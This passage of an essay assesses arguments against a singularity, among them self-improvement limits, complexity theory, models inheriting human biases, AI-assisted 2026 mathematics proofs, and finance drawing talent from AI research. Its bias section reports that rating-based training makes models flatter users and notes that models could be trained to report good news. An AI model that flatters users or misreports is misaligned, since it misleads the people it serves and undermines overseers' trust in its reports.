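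Bentley may still be right if "like ours" means alike in every respect, including hunger, fear and a body. But Good's argument requires only a machine that can design better machines.

Evolution may also explain why people can learn from few examples, which machines still do badly. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day will meet about 220 million by the age of twenty. A language model trained on ten trillion words has had about 45,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model learns about far more subjects than any twenty-year-old. A model can also pick up a new pattern from a handful of examples in its instructions, although it normally loses the pattern when the conversation ends. But a company that wants a machine to learn its own odd procedures, or a doctor facing a disease with thirty known cases, can't supply trillions of words. Sceptics can fairly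 point to this weakness, but it doesn't show how long the problem will last, and it hasn't stopped models from becoming good at work with plenty of examples, such as programming.

### Is there one thing called intelligence to turn up?

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody can, because each animal has its own mix of abilities. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He also thinks that human minds are specialised for human survival, and that no mind can be best at everything, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another. He therefore expects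 a machine that does everything to perform worse than machines that each do one thing.

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argues that intelligence is specialised and tied to an environment, so improving the brain without also improving the body, tools and culture around it won't make a mind endlessly more capable. In an early essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he wrote that the definition of intelligence made an "intelligence explosion" senseless, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate.

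The evidence on specialisation is mixed. Kelly thought an all-purpose mind would do many things tolerably and none very well, but language models are much more general than he expected useful AI to be. Their abilities are still uneven, though. A dedicated chess program still beats a language model at chess, and by Marcus's own count, systems that finish long research tasks still fail most of the feats in his bet. A single score for "intelligence" hides this unevenness, so Kelly's warning against ranking minds on a single ladder is sound.

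It's much less clear that specialisation would prevent a singularity. Kelly observes that machines as a class can outdo people at every physical feat, though no single machine beats an average person at everything. That didn't prevent the industrial revolution. In the same way, a collection of specialised systems could do AI research, even if none of them could match a squirrel's memory for where it buried its acorns. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. This is Good's hypothesis, and Kelly offers no reason why nobody could build such a mind.

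Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum. That question only makes sense if intelligence has a scale with a maximum, which he denies. Zoubin Ghahramani, quoted by Scientific American, shares Kelly's doubt about general intelligence but draws the opposite conclusion about humans, calling the usual view "pre-Copernican" because it puts the human brain at the pinnacle.

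Kelly also complained that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially. He could find no measure on which the machines themselves got twice as good at regular intervals. He asked Kurzweil for one, and Kurzweil replied that each added level of ability takes exponentially more computing and complexity, so exponential effort produces steady steps. Chollet likewise saw roughly linear progress in his own field. The time horizon is now the kind of measure Kelly wanted. A rise from ten seconds to three hours, for instance, is about ten doublings.

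Even so, whether this is exponential growth in intelligence depends on the scale, as Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. The same record is a straight line on a scale that adds one point for every doubling, and nobody has shown that a two-hour task takes twice the intelligence of a one-hour task. Asking which jobs a machine can do, and when, is safer than arguing about the shape of the curve.

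### Could a clever machine fail to improve itself?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, but thought a singularity improbable. He defined a singularity as a machine redesigning itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He gave six reasons for doubt.

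One argument is that speed isn't intelligence. A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. This is a good reply to people who expect faster chips to produce intelligence by themselves, but it has less force once a machine can do an engineer's job, because a machine working at ten times an engineer's speed would do ten years of thinking in one.

Walsh's second reason is that there is nothing special about human intelligence that would make it the point where runaway growth begins. It's one region on a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice. Believers in the singularity answer that people are the only creatures able to design new minds. Walsh replies that this assumes, without proof, that people are clever enough to build a machine that can take over designing them. He is right that this isn't logically certain, and the only way to find out is to try.

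Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments is that being able to do a task differs from being able to get better at learning. By 2016 neural networks had made large advances in speech recognition and vision, but people, rather than the networks, had improved the method that trained them. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners, and raw scores on IQ tests have risen only slowly over a century.

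His description of AI was accurate then but is out of date. By Anthropic's own ratings, AI now does about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. He also drew the distinction too sharply, because research on learning algorithms is itself a task that a system can be trained to do. It may still matter which part of the research AI does, since writing code and running experiments faster will help human researchers find better algorithms but still leaves them to do the finding.

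Fourth, the gains may shrink. Walsh notes that if each generation improves by only half as much as the one before, the machine can improve for ever without becoming more than twice as intelligent. This limit depends heavily on the fraction. A machine that starts at 1 and first gains 0.5 will approach 2 if each later gain is half the previous one, but 6 if each is 90 per cent of the previous one.

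Fifth, intelligence may have limits, either physical ones such as the speed of light or ones that emerge from complexity. Walsh's example of the second kind is Dunbar's number, the limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in a human social group. He admits that human intelligence may be nowhere near the limit but adds that it may also be close, so the argument supports neither side.

His last reason comes from the theory of computation, which shows that computers cannot solve some problems, however fast they become. Naam starts from the same idea and tries to calculate how it would affect a machine that designs its own successor.

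### Naam's calculation

In two posts from early 2014, Naam argued that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Modeling a molecule exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which nobody attempts for more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximate methods, the work grows with the square of the number of particles, so doubling the particles quadruples the work. Naam asked what would happen if the difficulty of designing intelligence grew in a similar way.

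If a human team with capacity 1 builds an AI with capacity 2, and difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence sought, then each new machine's capacity is twice the square root of its designer's. The first AI builds one with capacity 2.83, about 40 per cent better than itself. That one builds a machine with capacity 3.36, only 19 per cent better. The series approaches 4, so the first AI's successors never become more than twice as intelligent as it was.

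Naam's original figure was more dramatic. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, quotes the first version, in which the AI's successor is only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI. That version took the square root of the AI's capacity, 2, as the successor's capacity, which gives about 1.41, or about 70 per cent of 2. But by that rule the human team, with capacity 1, could only have built a machine with capacity 1, when it had just built one with capacity 2. Gwern adds that a machine could copy itself and get a successor 100 per cent as good. Naam's updated text gives the corrected numbers.

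The correction doesn't change Naam's conclusion. One of his readers, Paul Baumbart, plotted the series for several levels of difficulty, and Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. The table shows some cases, all with a team of capacity 1 and a first AI of capacity 2.

| Difficulty grows with | Second AI | Third AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | 4 | 8 | None |
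| Its power of 1.1 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 2,048 |
| Its power of 1.5 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 8 |
| Its square | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 |
| Its cube | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.83 |

With a power of 1.1, growth levels off only at about two thousand times the capacity of the original team, so a ceiling is not always reassuring. Nobody has measured the right power for designing minds, and Naam bases the square on an analogy with chemistry. *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (Hertling, 2014) compares the whole question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies quantities that nobody knows precisely.

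The ceiling also depends on giving every generation the same time and hardware. If the work still grows with the square of capacity, as in Naam's model, an AI with capacity 2 must do four times the original team's work to build one with capacity 4. It works twice as fast as the team, so it needs twice as long. The next doubling, from 4 to 8, takes four times as long as the team needed. Each doubling is slower than the last, so there is no intelligence explosion, but there is no ceiling either. If the AI also runs copies of itself, two for the first of these doublings and four for the next, every doubling takes the same time. An explosion would require the number of copies to grow even faster. This calculation assumes that the copies divide the work perfectly, which large teams never do.

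So the square law is an obstacle to an explosion on fixed hardware, but it doesn't show that self-improvement must stop. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for gains that explode, a lasting increase in the speed of progress, or gains that quickly fizzle out.

Naam also cites Intel, which employs tens of thousands of people and uses vast numbers of processors to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop helped to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the doublings didn't come faster over time. The example shows that a feedback loop can run for decades without exploding. It's weaker evidence about AI, because better chips didn't make Intel's engineers smarter, and Intel couldn't make copies of its best engineer.

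### Can hard problems have good enough answers?

Complexity theory studies how the work an algorithm needs to do grows with the size of the problem. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion routes to choose from, and each extra city multiplies the number. According to Gwern, sceptics argue from such facts that most tasks that call for intelligence are hard in this sense, so even a much better machine could solve only slightly larger problems. They conclude that the rewards would also be only slightly larger, and that this gain would make little difference in the long run. The argument fails if any of these steps is false, and Gwern thinks that each is doubtful or false.

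The theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people usually don't need. For example, researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the best possible one. Naam objects that an approximate answer may be wrong, which is a reasonable concern about a machine that is redesigning itself. But protein folding was one of his own examples of a hard problem, and in 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 learned from examples to predict the shapes of many proteins without simulating every atom. Although this didn't solve all of computational chemistry, it showed that a problem can have a good approximate solution even when it is intractable in its exact form.

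Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and the efficiency of the program. Gwern argues that these can differ by several orders of magnitude, enough for one agent to solve problems several times larger than another can. How much this helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a machine a thousand times faster can handle a problem about 32 times larger. If the work doubles with every added city, the same machine can add only ten cities. Extra speed therefore helps very little with the hardest problems, and the case against the sceptics has to rest on approximation.

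Small advantages can still have large effects where agents compete. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 was rated about 3358. By the standard formula, the program should score about 94 per cent against him and, with no draws, win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Gwern makes the same point about brains. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, yet people control the planet. These examples are about how much an advantage matters once a machine has it, and they don't show that the machine could quickly gain another.

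Walsh had already conceded that AI gets round many intractable problems with rules of thumb, but he added that rules of thumb have limits too. Gwern can agree, since he claims only that neither people nor machines are omnipotent. The strength of Walsh's objection depends on what kind of problem designing better AI is. If it were like finding an encryption key, where a nearly correct answer is useless, each advance could come to require more resources than anyone has. So far it has been more like planning a delivery route, where a slightly better answer is useful and can build on the last one.

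## Would machines made by humans inherit human weaknesses?

People get tired, repeat things they have heard and tell their bosses what the bosses want to hear. Some sceptics expect machines made by people to have the same weaknesses, and therefore to level off near human ability. They may mean that flawed designers can only build flawed machines, that a mind modelled on the brain will keep the brain's limits, or that a program trained on human records will copy human errors. Different evidence bears on each claim, and only the third describes how companies build AI today.

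### Flawed designers

People who make mistakes in long division have built calculators that do it correctly. A designer needs a correct method and a way to test whether the machine follows it, but doesn't need to be reliable at the task.

Designers' mistakes do get into machines as bugs. Mathematicians write proofs in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check every step, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs of its own. Programmers have therefore written its kernel, the small part that does the checking, in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their faults were independent, both would accept the same bad proof about once in a million. This works even if the programmers are no more careful than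 before, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

The novelist Charles Stross, a singularity sceptic, expected builders to leave human weaknesses out of their machines. In CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*, a repost of his 2011 essay, he writes that people want machines that respond to their needs but don't need sleep and aren't lazy, emotionally unstable or driven by motivations of their own. He doubts that superintelligence will come because it would first require human-equivalent AI, which he thinks unlikely. He argues that human intelligence arises from human physiology and persisted because it helped our ancestors survive, and that nobody who wants useful work from a machine would fund one with that kind of intelligence. He expects machines to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

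Companies mostly sell AI as an assistant, so Stross was partly right, but an assistant can also do research. If an obedient machine can design a better one whenever its owner asks, Good's argument works even if the machine has no goals of its own. Stross also assumed that builders would hold back, but one reader replied under the essay that he would build a machine with a sense of self tomorrow if he could, and could name half a dozen others who would. Stross says he can't prove there will be no singularity.

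### Copied brains

Kevin Korb, the Monash computer scientist whom Kruel interviewed, thought that a singularity would follow if human-level AI came from a breakthrough in design. If it came from mimicking very fine recordings of a brain, he said, a singularity wouldn't necessarily follow and might never happen. He didn't explain why, but the likely reason is that an engineer who copied a brain without understanding it could match the original but wouldn't know how to improve it. A commenter on Stross's essay wrote that the brain may be so optimised for its evolved purpose that it is hard to adjust.

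Richard Loosemore wanted AI to stay close to the human design, but he still expected something substantially better to follow immediately, because engineers could at least increase the clock speed. He and Korb could both be right. A copied mathematician running at a hundred times normal speed would have the same blind spots and be just as easily distracted. The speed alone would change mathematics a great deal, even if the copy never had an idea the original couldn't have had. But copying a brain is much further off than other routes to human-level AI, so we can learn little from its limits about the systems that companies are building now.

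In Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 2015 that AI gains its power by leaving out the overhead of a human mind, including its worries, allegiances and "distractability". Current systems do without sleep and careers, but they can evidently still be distracted, a weakness that looks human, without having a brain like ours. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant remark to maths problems, that cats sleep most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer from a model trained to reason.

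### What models pick up from human records

In *You Are What You Eat* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Andy Clark argued that any general AI would have to learn from the words and images people leave online, since nothing else holds so many general facts about the world. That prediction has held up well.

He suspected that such machines, fed on human records, would form human-like concepts and might even apply emotional and ethical labels roughly as people do, contrary to the common view that they would be alien. He called the idea tentative and a little playful, and he never claimed that such machines couldn't think better than people. But a machine that gets its concepts from human records may also pick up the mistakes in them.

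Early language models did repeat common falsehoods. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, 817 questions on subjects where many people hold false beliefs, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if they were better at imitating people. The researchers wrote the questions to catch models out, so the 58 per cent does not measure general accuracy. Later training on human feedback raised the scores.

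Models also reason badly in some of the ways that people do. People accept an invalid argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion. An example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, where the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models had the same bias.

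In a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, language models exaggerated one human bias and showed another that the human participants didn't have. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to several models and to a sample of Americans. People tend to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing, and the models did so even more strongly. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice, unlike the human answers, could flip with the wording of the question. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

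Flattery comes from the same stage of training. Companies ask people to rate answers, then adjust the model to produce answers that score well, and people like to hear that they are right. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, and that participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Cleaning up the text the model learns from wouldn't remove this weakness, because it comes from the people who rate the answers.

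### How a system can exceed its teachers

None of this limits machines to human level, because a system that learns from many people can be better than any of them. Suppose 101 people vote on yes-or-no questions and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose they all share a misconception that gives them the wrong answer to a fifth of the questions. The majority then can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many people vote. With 101 voters it gets very close to 80 per cent, because voters who are still right 60 per cent of the time overall must be right on 75 per cent of the remaining questions, and if their errors on those are independent, the majority is almost always right.

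In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues found this effect in chess. They trained models to predict moves in online games between players rated no higher than 1,000, then had the models strongly favour the most probable move. The models played at a rating of about 1,500. With a gap that large, the stronger player should score about 95 per cent. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most probable move tends not to be a blunder. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't outplay them in this way. The researchers attributed this to less variety in the games.

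Voting doesn't help with errors that everybody shares. To correct those, a system needs some way to find out that its teachers were wrong. In Go, the results of games provide one. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught program but played much worse.

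A self-taught program can still have weaknesses of its own. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human and also trained by self-play. He used a tactic that another computer program had helped to find and that an ordinary club player would have noticed.

Companies now apply the same principle to language models through reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of imitation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that it had trained by rewarding correct answers, without using worked human solutions at that stage. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

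Yang Yue and colleagues gave sceptics a good reply later that year. They found that, given many attempts at each problem, models solved at least as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it. The training may therefore have made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally, without taking them beyond what they had learned from people. School competitions can't show whether models have gone further, because people have already solved the problems.

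### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved problems are a better test, since there is no human solution to copy. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of them and offered $1 million for each. Fields Medalist Alain Connes said at the time that they were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*. By late November 2026, AI had played a large part in claimed solutions to two of the problems and half of another.

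| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Lean code compiles; Clay is reviewing it |
| Kakeya conjecture, in any number of dimensions | 26 October | Proof released for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Proof released for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Five physicists accept it; written proof withheld |
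| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | 20 November | Nobody outside can fully check it yet |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean specialists have certified it |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth in these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can happen. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and the computing would have cost about $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

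The proof uses an outside force, such as stirring, to push a fluid that starts at rest. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Clay's official statement of the problem allows this. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but its prize rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The question without an outside force remained open. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a paper claiming a blowup in that case too, but they didn't include a data file that others need to check a key step.

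Confidence in OpenAI's result rests mainly on a version of the proof written in Lean code, which compiled. The company published it alongside a 166-page paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the result, if it holds up, would be the most important proof found by AI so far, by a significant margin.

However, the code and the paper don't contain the same proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared them and found several mismatches. One estimate in the paper controls a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it proves less than the paper claims. They conclude that the code shows the theorem to be correct but doesn't verify the written argument, which they don't claim is wrong. OpenAI responded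 that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot to turn a faulty proof into Lean code. The proof claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is false because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors. This is a bad translation for someone who wants to know whether the original argument was sound, but the chatbot didn't copy the human mistake, because code containing it wouldn't have compiled.

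### How much of it came from people?

The Navier–Stokes result is ambiguous evidence that a machine can surpass the people it learned from. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected this problem to be the next of the seven to be solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close, with help from AI tools that included OpenAI's, and Buckmaster believes that OpenAI was tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denies using their work. If Buckmaster is right, the system got a central idea from people and completed the work faster than they could. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) described the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

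People also contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* recounts. In his note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he hasn't yet mastered those parts of the argument.

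He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. An error by Alpöge or Claude is therefore very unlikely to have survived, even though no person has followed the whole argument.

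In proving a result about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, OpenAI's machine mostly seems to have lacked a human weakness, the reluctance to spend years on very complicated work. Physicists already trusted the theory, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically sound. The machine's proof runs to 1,147 pages and builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. But there was only one, and few others were willing to take on the work. The other half of the problem concerns the masses of the particles that the theory predicts. Witten sees no comparable work for AI to build on there, and guesses that a solution is "pretty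 far off". A sceptic could fairly say that machines have shown far more stamina than people but have not yet shown that they can do without people's ideas.

OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may be the better evidence against a human ceiling. The hypothesis is, roughly, that no algorithm can solve a certain kind of logic puzzle much faster than by an exponentially long search. Computer scientists had long assumed it was true, and models learned from papers that assumed it. If the disproof survives scrutiny, a system trained on human records will have overturned a belief shared by nearly all the people it learned from, which a vote among those people could never have done.

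### What happens where nobody can check the answer?

Mathematics suits machines that make mistakes, because a checker can discard the wrong proofs. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. In 10,000 attempts it will find about ten on average, and almost certainly at least one. A perfect checker would accept only the correct proofs. With the same model, a checker that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad proofs would also let through about 100 false ones, so an accepted proof would have only a 9 per cent chance of being correct.

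Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, as Hindustan Times points out. Researchers there have to test an idea in the laboratory or on patients, which is slow, or rely on experts, who can make the same errors as the model. Inherited flaws can then delay capability itself, because a system that can't detect its mistakes will fail at long projects, however impressive its best work is. In fields with quick and strict tests, the same flaws mostly waste computing time.

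AI research falls somewhere between the two. Engineers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error rate on fresh data, or whether a program runs faster. Machines can improve such things even if they share many human biases. It's harder to test whether a research direction is worth years of work, or whether a more capable model is also more honest. If the people judging honesty prefer to hear good news, a company could train its models to report good news, which would make them less trustworthy even as their measured abilities kept rising.

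## Has finance drawn away the talent that AI research needs?

In 2016 Barack Obama complained in The Economist that too many potential physicists and engineers spent their careers moving money around instead of innovating. Christina Romer, who had chaired his Council of Economic Advisers, said much the same in 2009, according to Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?*. The complaint extends naturally to machine intelligence, because trading firms and AI companies both want people who are very good at mathematics and programming. Applied to AI, it becomes an argument in four steps:

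1. Finance pays more than research does.
2. The pay attracts people who would otherwise have advanced AI.
3. Without them, the field moves more slowly.
4. The loss is big enough to push human-level machine intelligence back by decades.

This is a general argument about talent, not the position of any particular sceptic. People who think about AI have noticed that finance competes for the same people. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world, and Yudkowsky imagined an AI research project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds. But he wanted the project for safety, and he didn't suggest that hedge funds were holding AI back.

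The best single example of finance drawing talent away from AI research is probably IBM's translation group. Around 1990, the group, which included Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, worked out how to translate between languages statistically. Their programs learned from Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French, without rules written by linguists. In 1993 Brown and Mercer left for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund that one writer, quoted by Marin and Vona (2023), calls "the best physics and mathematics department in the world". Several colleagues followed them. Few other researchers used the method until 1999, when a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University rebuilt the IBM programs and released them for free. Finance may therefore have delayed machine translation by up to six years, although slow computers and a shortage of data also slowed its progress. The delay could have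 been longer if the group hadn't published its mathematics before leaving.

### Does high pay mean a brain drain?

The first step of the argument was true for a long time. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares pay in American finance with pay in the rest of the private sector from 1909 to 2006. Finance paid well until the 1930s, lost nearly all of its lead by 1980, and then moved ahead again. By 2006 its average worker earned 70 per cent more than the average worker in other industries, and about 50 per cent more after adjusting for education. Engineers with postgraduate degrees earned roughly as much as similarly educated financiers until 1980, then fell steadily behind.

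Some of the 50 per cent pay premium in finance makes up for risk. Pay varies more from person to person than it used to, more of it comes late in a career, and workers are more likely to lose their jobs. Philippon and Reshef calculate that these changes can explain at most half of the premium.

The timing counts against the idea that finance slowed AI by drawing away talent. From 1950 to 1980, finance paid about the same as other industries and its workers were no more educated. AI researchers therefore faced little competition from Wall Street in the field's first 25 years, yet they came nowhere near their goals. Deep learning took off after 2012, when finance was paying very well. This comparison can't settle the question because computers had improved so much in the meantime, but a shortage of clever people doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

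High pay also doesn't prove the second step. Suppose a bank has 100 jobs and doubles the salaries. Many more people apply, but the bank still hires only 100, and the rest work elsewhere. The drain grows only if the bank adds jobs or uses the larger pool of applicants to hire more able people. If it does neither, the extra money is a rent, meaning pay above what is needed to attract someone of the same ability. Firms may pay rents because complex work is hard to monitor, because staff think they deserve a share of the profits, or because the owners have little control. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2009), an earlier version of their study, estimates that rents account for 30 to 50 per cent of the recent pay gap.

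In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2022) examined whether finance in Sweden had recruited more talented people as its pay rose. They matched everybody's earnings between 1990 and 2017 to measures of ability. For men, these were armed forces tests of cognitive and other abilities, which most had taken before choosing careers, and for women they were school grades. Average pay in finance rose from 110 per cent of pay elsewhere in the mid-1980s to 170 per cent by 2014, but the people in finance didn't become more talented, either on average or at the top. Talent and education together explain at most a fifth of the rise in relative pay, while profits that firms shared with their staff account for up to half. Pay rose faster in finance than elsewhere even for secretaries and doorkeepers, whom banks didn't have to recruit from research.

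Böhm and colleagues found that people tend to enter finance young, and they have some evidence that family ties and local connections help. This may help explain why talented outsiders didn't push their way in, since both would keep out a physicist who wanted to change careers at thirty-five.

Their study rules out a growing drain in Sweden but not a constant one. Finance workers there were more talented than average throughout, so the industry always employed people who could have done other difficult work. Sweden also has no equivalent of Wall Street. *Finance and the Misallocation of Scientific, Engineering and Mathematical Talent*, an earlier version of Marin and Vona's study, found that between 1980 and 2014 the share of people with scientific and mathematical skills grew faster in American finance than in high-tech industries. The growth was strongest in investment banking, and the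 recession after 2008 didn't reverse it.

Both results could be true. A bank that replaces economists with equally clever physicists doesn't raise the average ability of its staff, so a study like the Swedish one would find no change. AI research could still lose, because the physicist is more likely than the economist to have been useful there. The American result is therefore more worrying for AI, though it shows only where people worked, not what they would have done otherwise.

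### Which graduates go to Wall Street?

Shu studied the choice more directly by matching records of bachelor's graduates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to American patents. She asked whether the likely inventors were the ones who chose finance. Among science and engineering majors in the classes of 1994 to 2008, those with grades one standard deviation higher went on to produce about 40 per cent more patents. But in the classes of 2006 to 2008, just before the financial crisis, the same difference in grades went with a 44 per cent lower chance of a first job in finance. About 9 per cent of these majors went into finance overall, so this amounts to a fall from roughly 9 to 5 per cent.

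Shu found a similar pattern among the top scorers in the Putnam Competition, an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. The top five each year become Putnam Fellows. She traced the careers of 462 people who had placed in the top hundred. The Fellows among them were significantly less likely than the others to have worked in finance, even as interns, and more likely to be in research. High scorers from Harvard, however, went into finance much more often than those from other universities.

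Patents are a poor measure of AI research, which mostly appears as papers and code, and grades are an imperfect measure of ability. A talented student who has already decided on banking has little reason to work hard in an advanced physics course, and the gap in grades was widest in the final year. Shu thinks that if finance diverts people from science, it probably does so when they choose what to study at the start of university, rather than when they graduate.

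She used the crisis to check this, because jobs in finance became scarce while the class of 2012 were in their first year at MIT. About 3 per cent of the class seem to have majored in science or engineering as a result. These students' admission scores were below the class average. Older students, who had already put work into a subject, didn't switch. So the prospect of a job in finance does affect what people study, but the MIT students it affected weren't the most promising future scientists.

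### How long a delay could the loss cause?

The usual source for the third step is *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991). They distinguish work that creates wealth from work that mostly redistributes it, which they call rent seeking. In their model, everyone starts each period with the best technique from the period before, and the ablest entrepreneur's ability determines how much that technique improves. If the ablest person could raise productivity by 3 per cent a year but becomes a trader, and the next ablest raises it by 2 per cent, productivity takes 35 years to double instead of 23.

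Their evidence is much weaker than the model. They had data on 91 countries but none on finance, so they used the share of students enrolled in law as a proxy for rent seeking and the share in engineering as a proxy for innovation. When the share of engineering students was 10 percentage points higher, growth was about 0.5 points a year faster between 1970 and 1985. When the share of law students was 10 points higher, growth was 0.3 points slower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The result for law became statistically significant only among the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, and only after adjusting for investment, schooling, government spending and revolutions. Countries with many engineers also did other things that help growth, such as investing more and sending more children to school.

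Murphy and his colleagues also accept that the line between the two kinds of work is too sharp. Traders make prices more accurate, which may lower the cost of capital for firms that innovate. One of their examples of wasted talent is Lavoisier, who transformed chemistry even though his main occupation was collecting taxes.

The third step is plausible even without this evidence, since a field with fewer good people will usually make less progress. The fourth needs some arithmetic. More than a fifth of MIT's mathematics majors in the classes of 2006 to 2008 who reported a first destination went into finance, so 20 per cent is a reasonable guess at a heavy loss of talent. Researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so output tends to rise more slowly than their number. If it rises as the square root of their number, losing 20 per cent of them cuts output by about 11 per cent (1 − √0.8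 ≈ 0.11), assuming those who leave are as able as those who stay.

The table shows how various losses would affect a research programme that would otherwise take twenty years. In the last two rows, ten exceptional people in a field of 1,000 produce half the progress, divided equally among them, and the square-root rule applies only to everyone else.

| Who leaves | Output lost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
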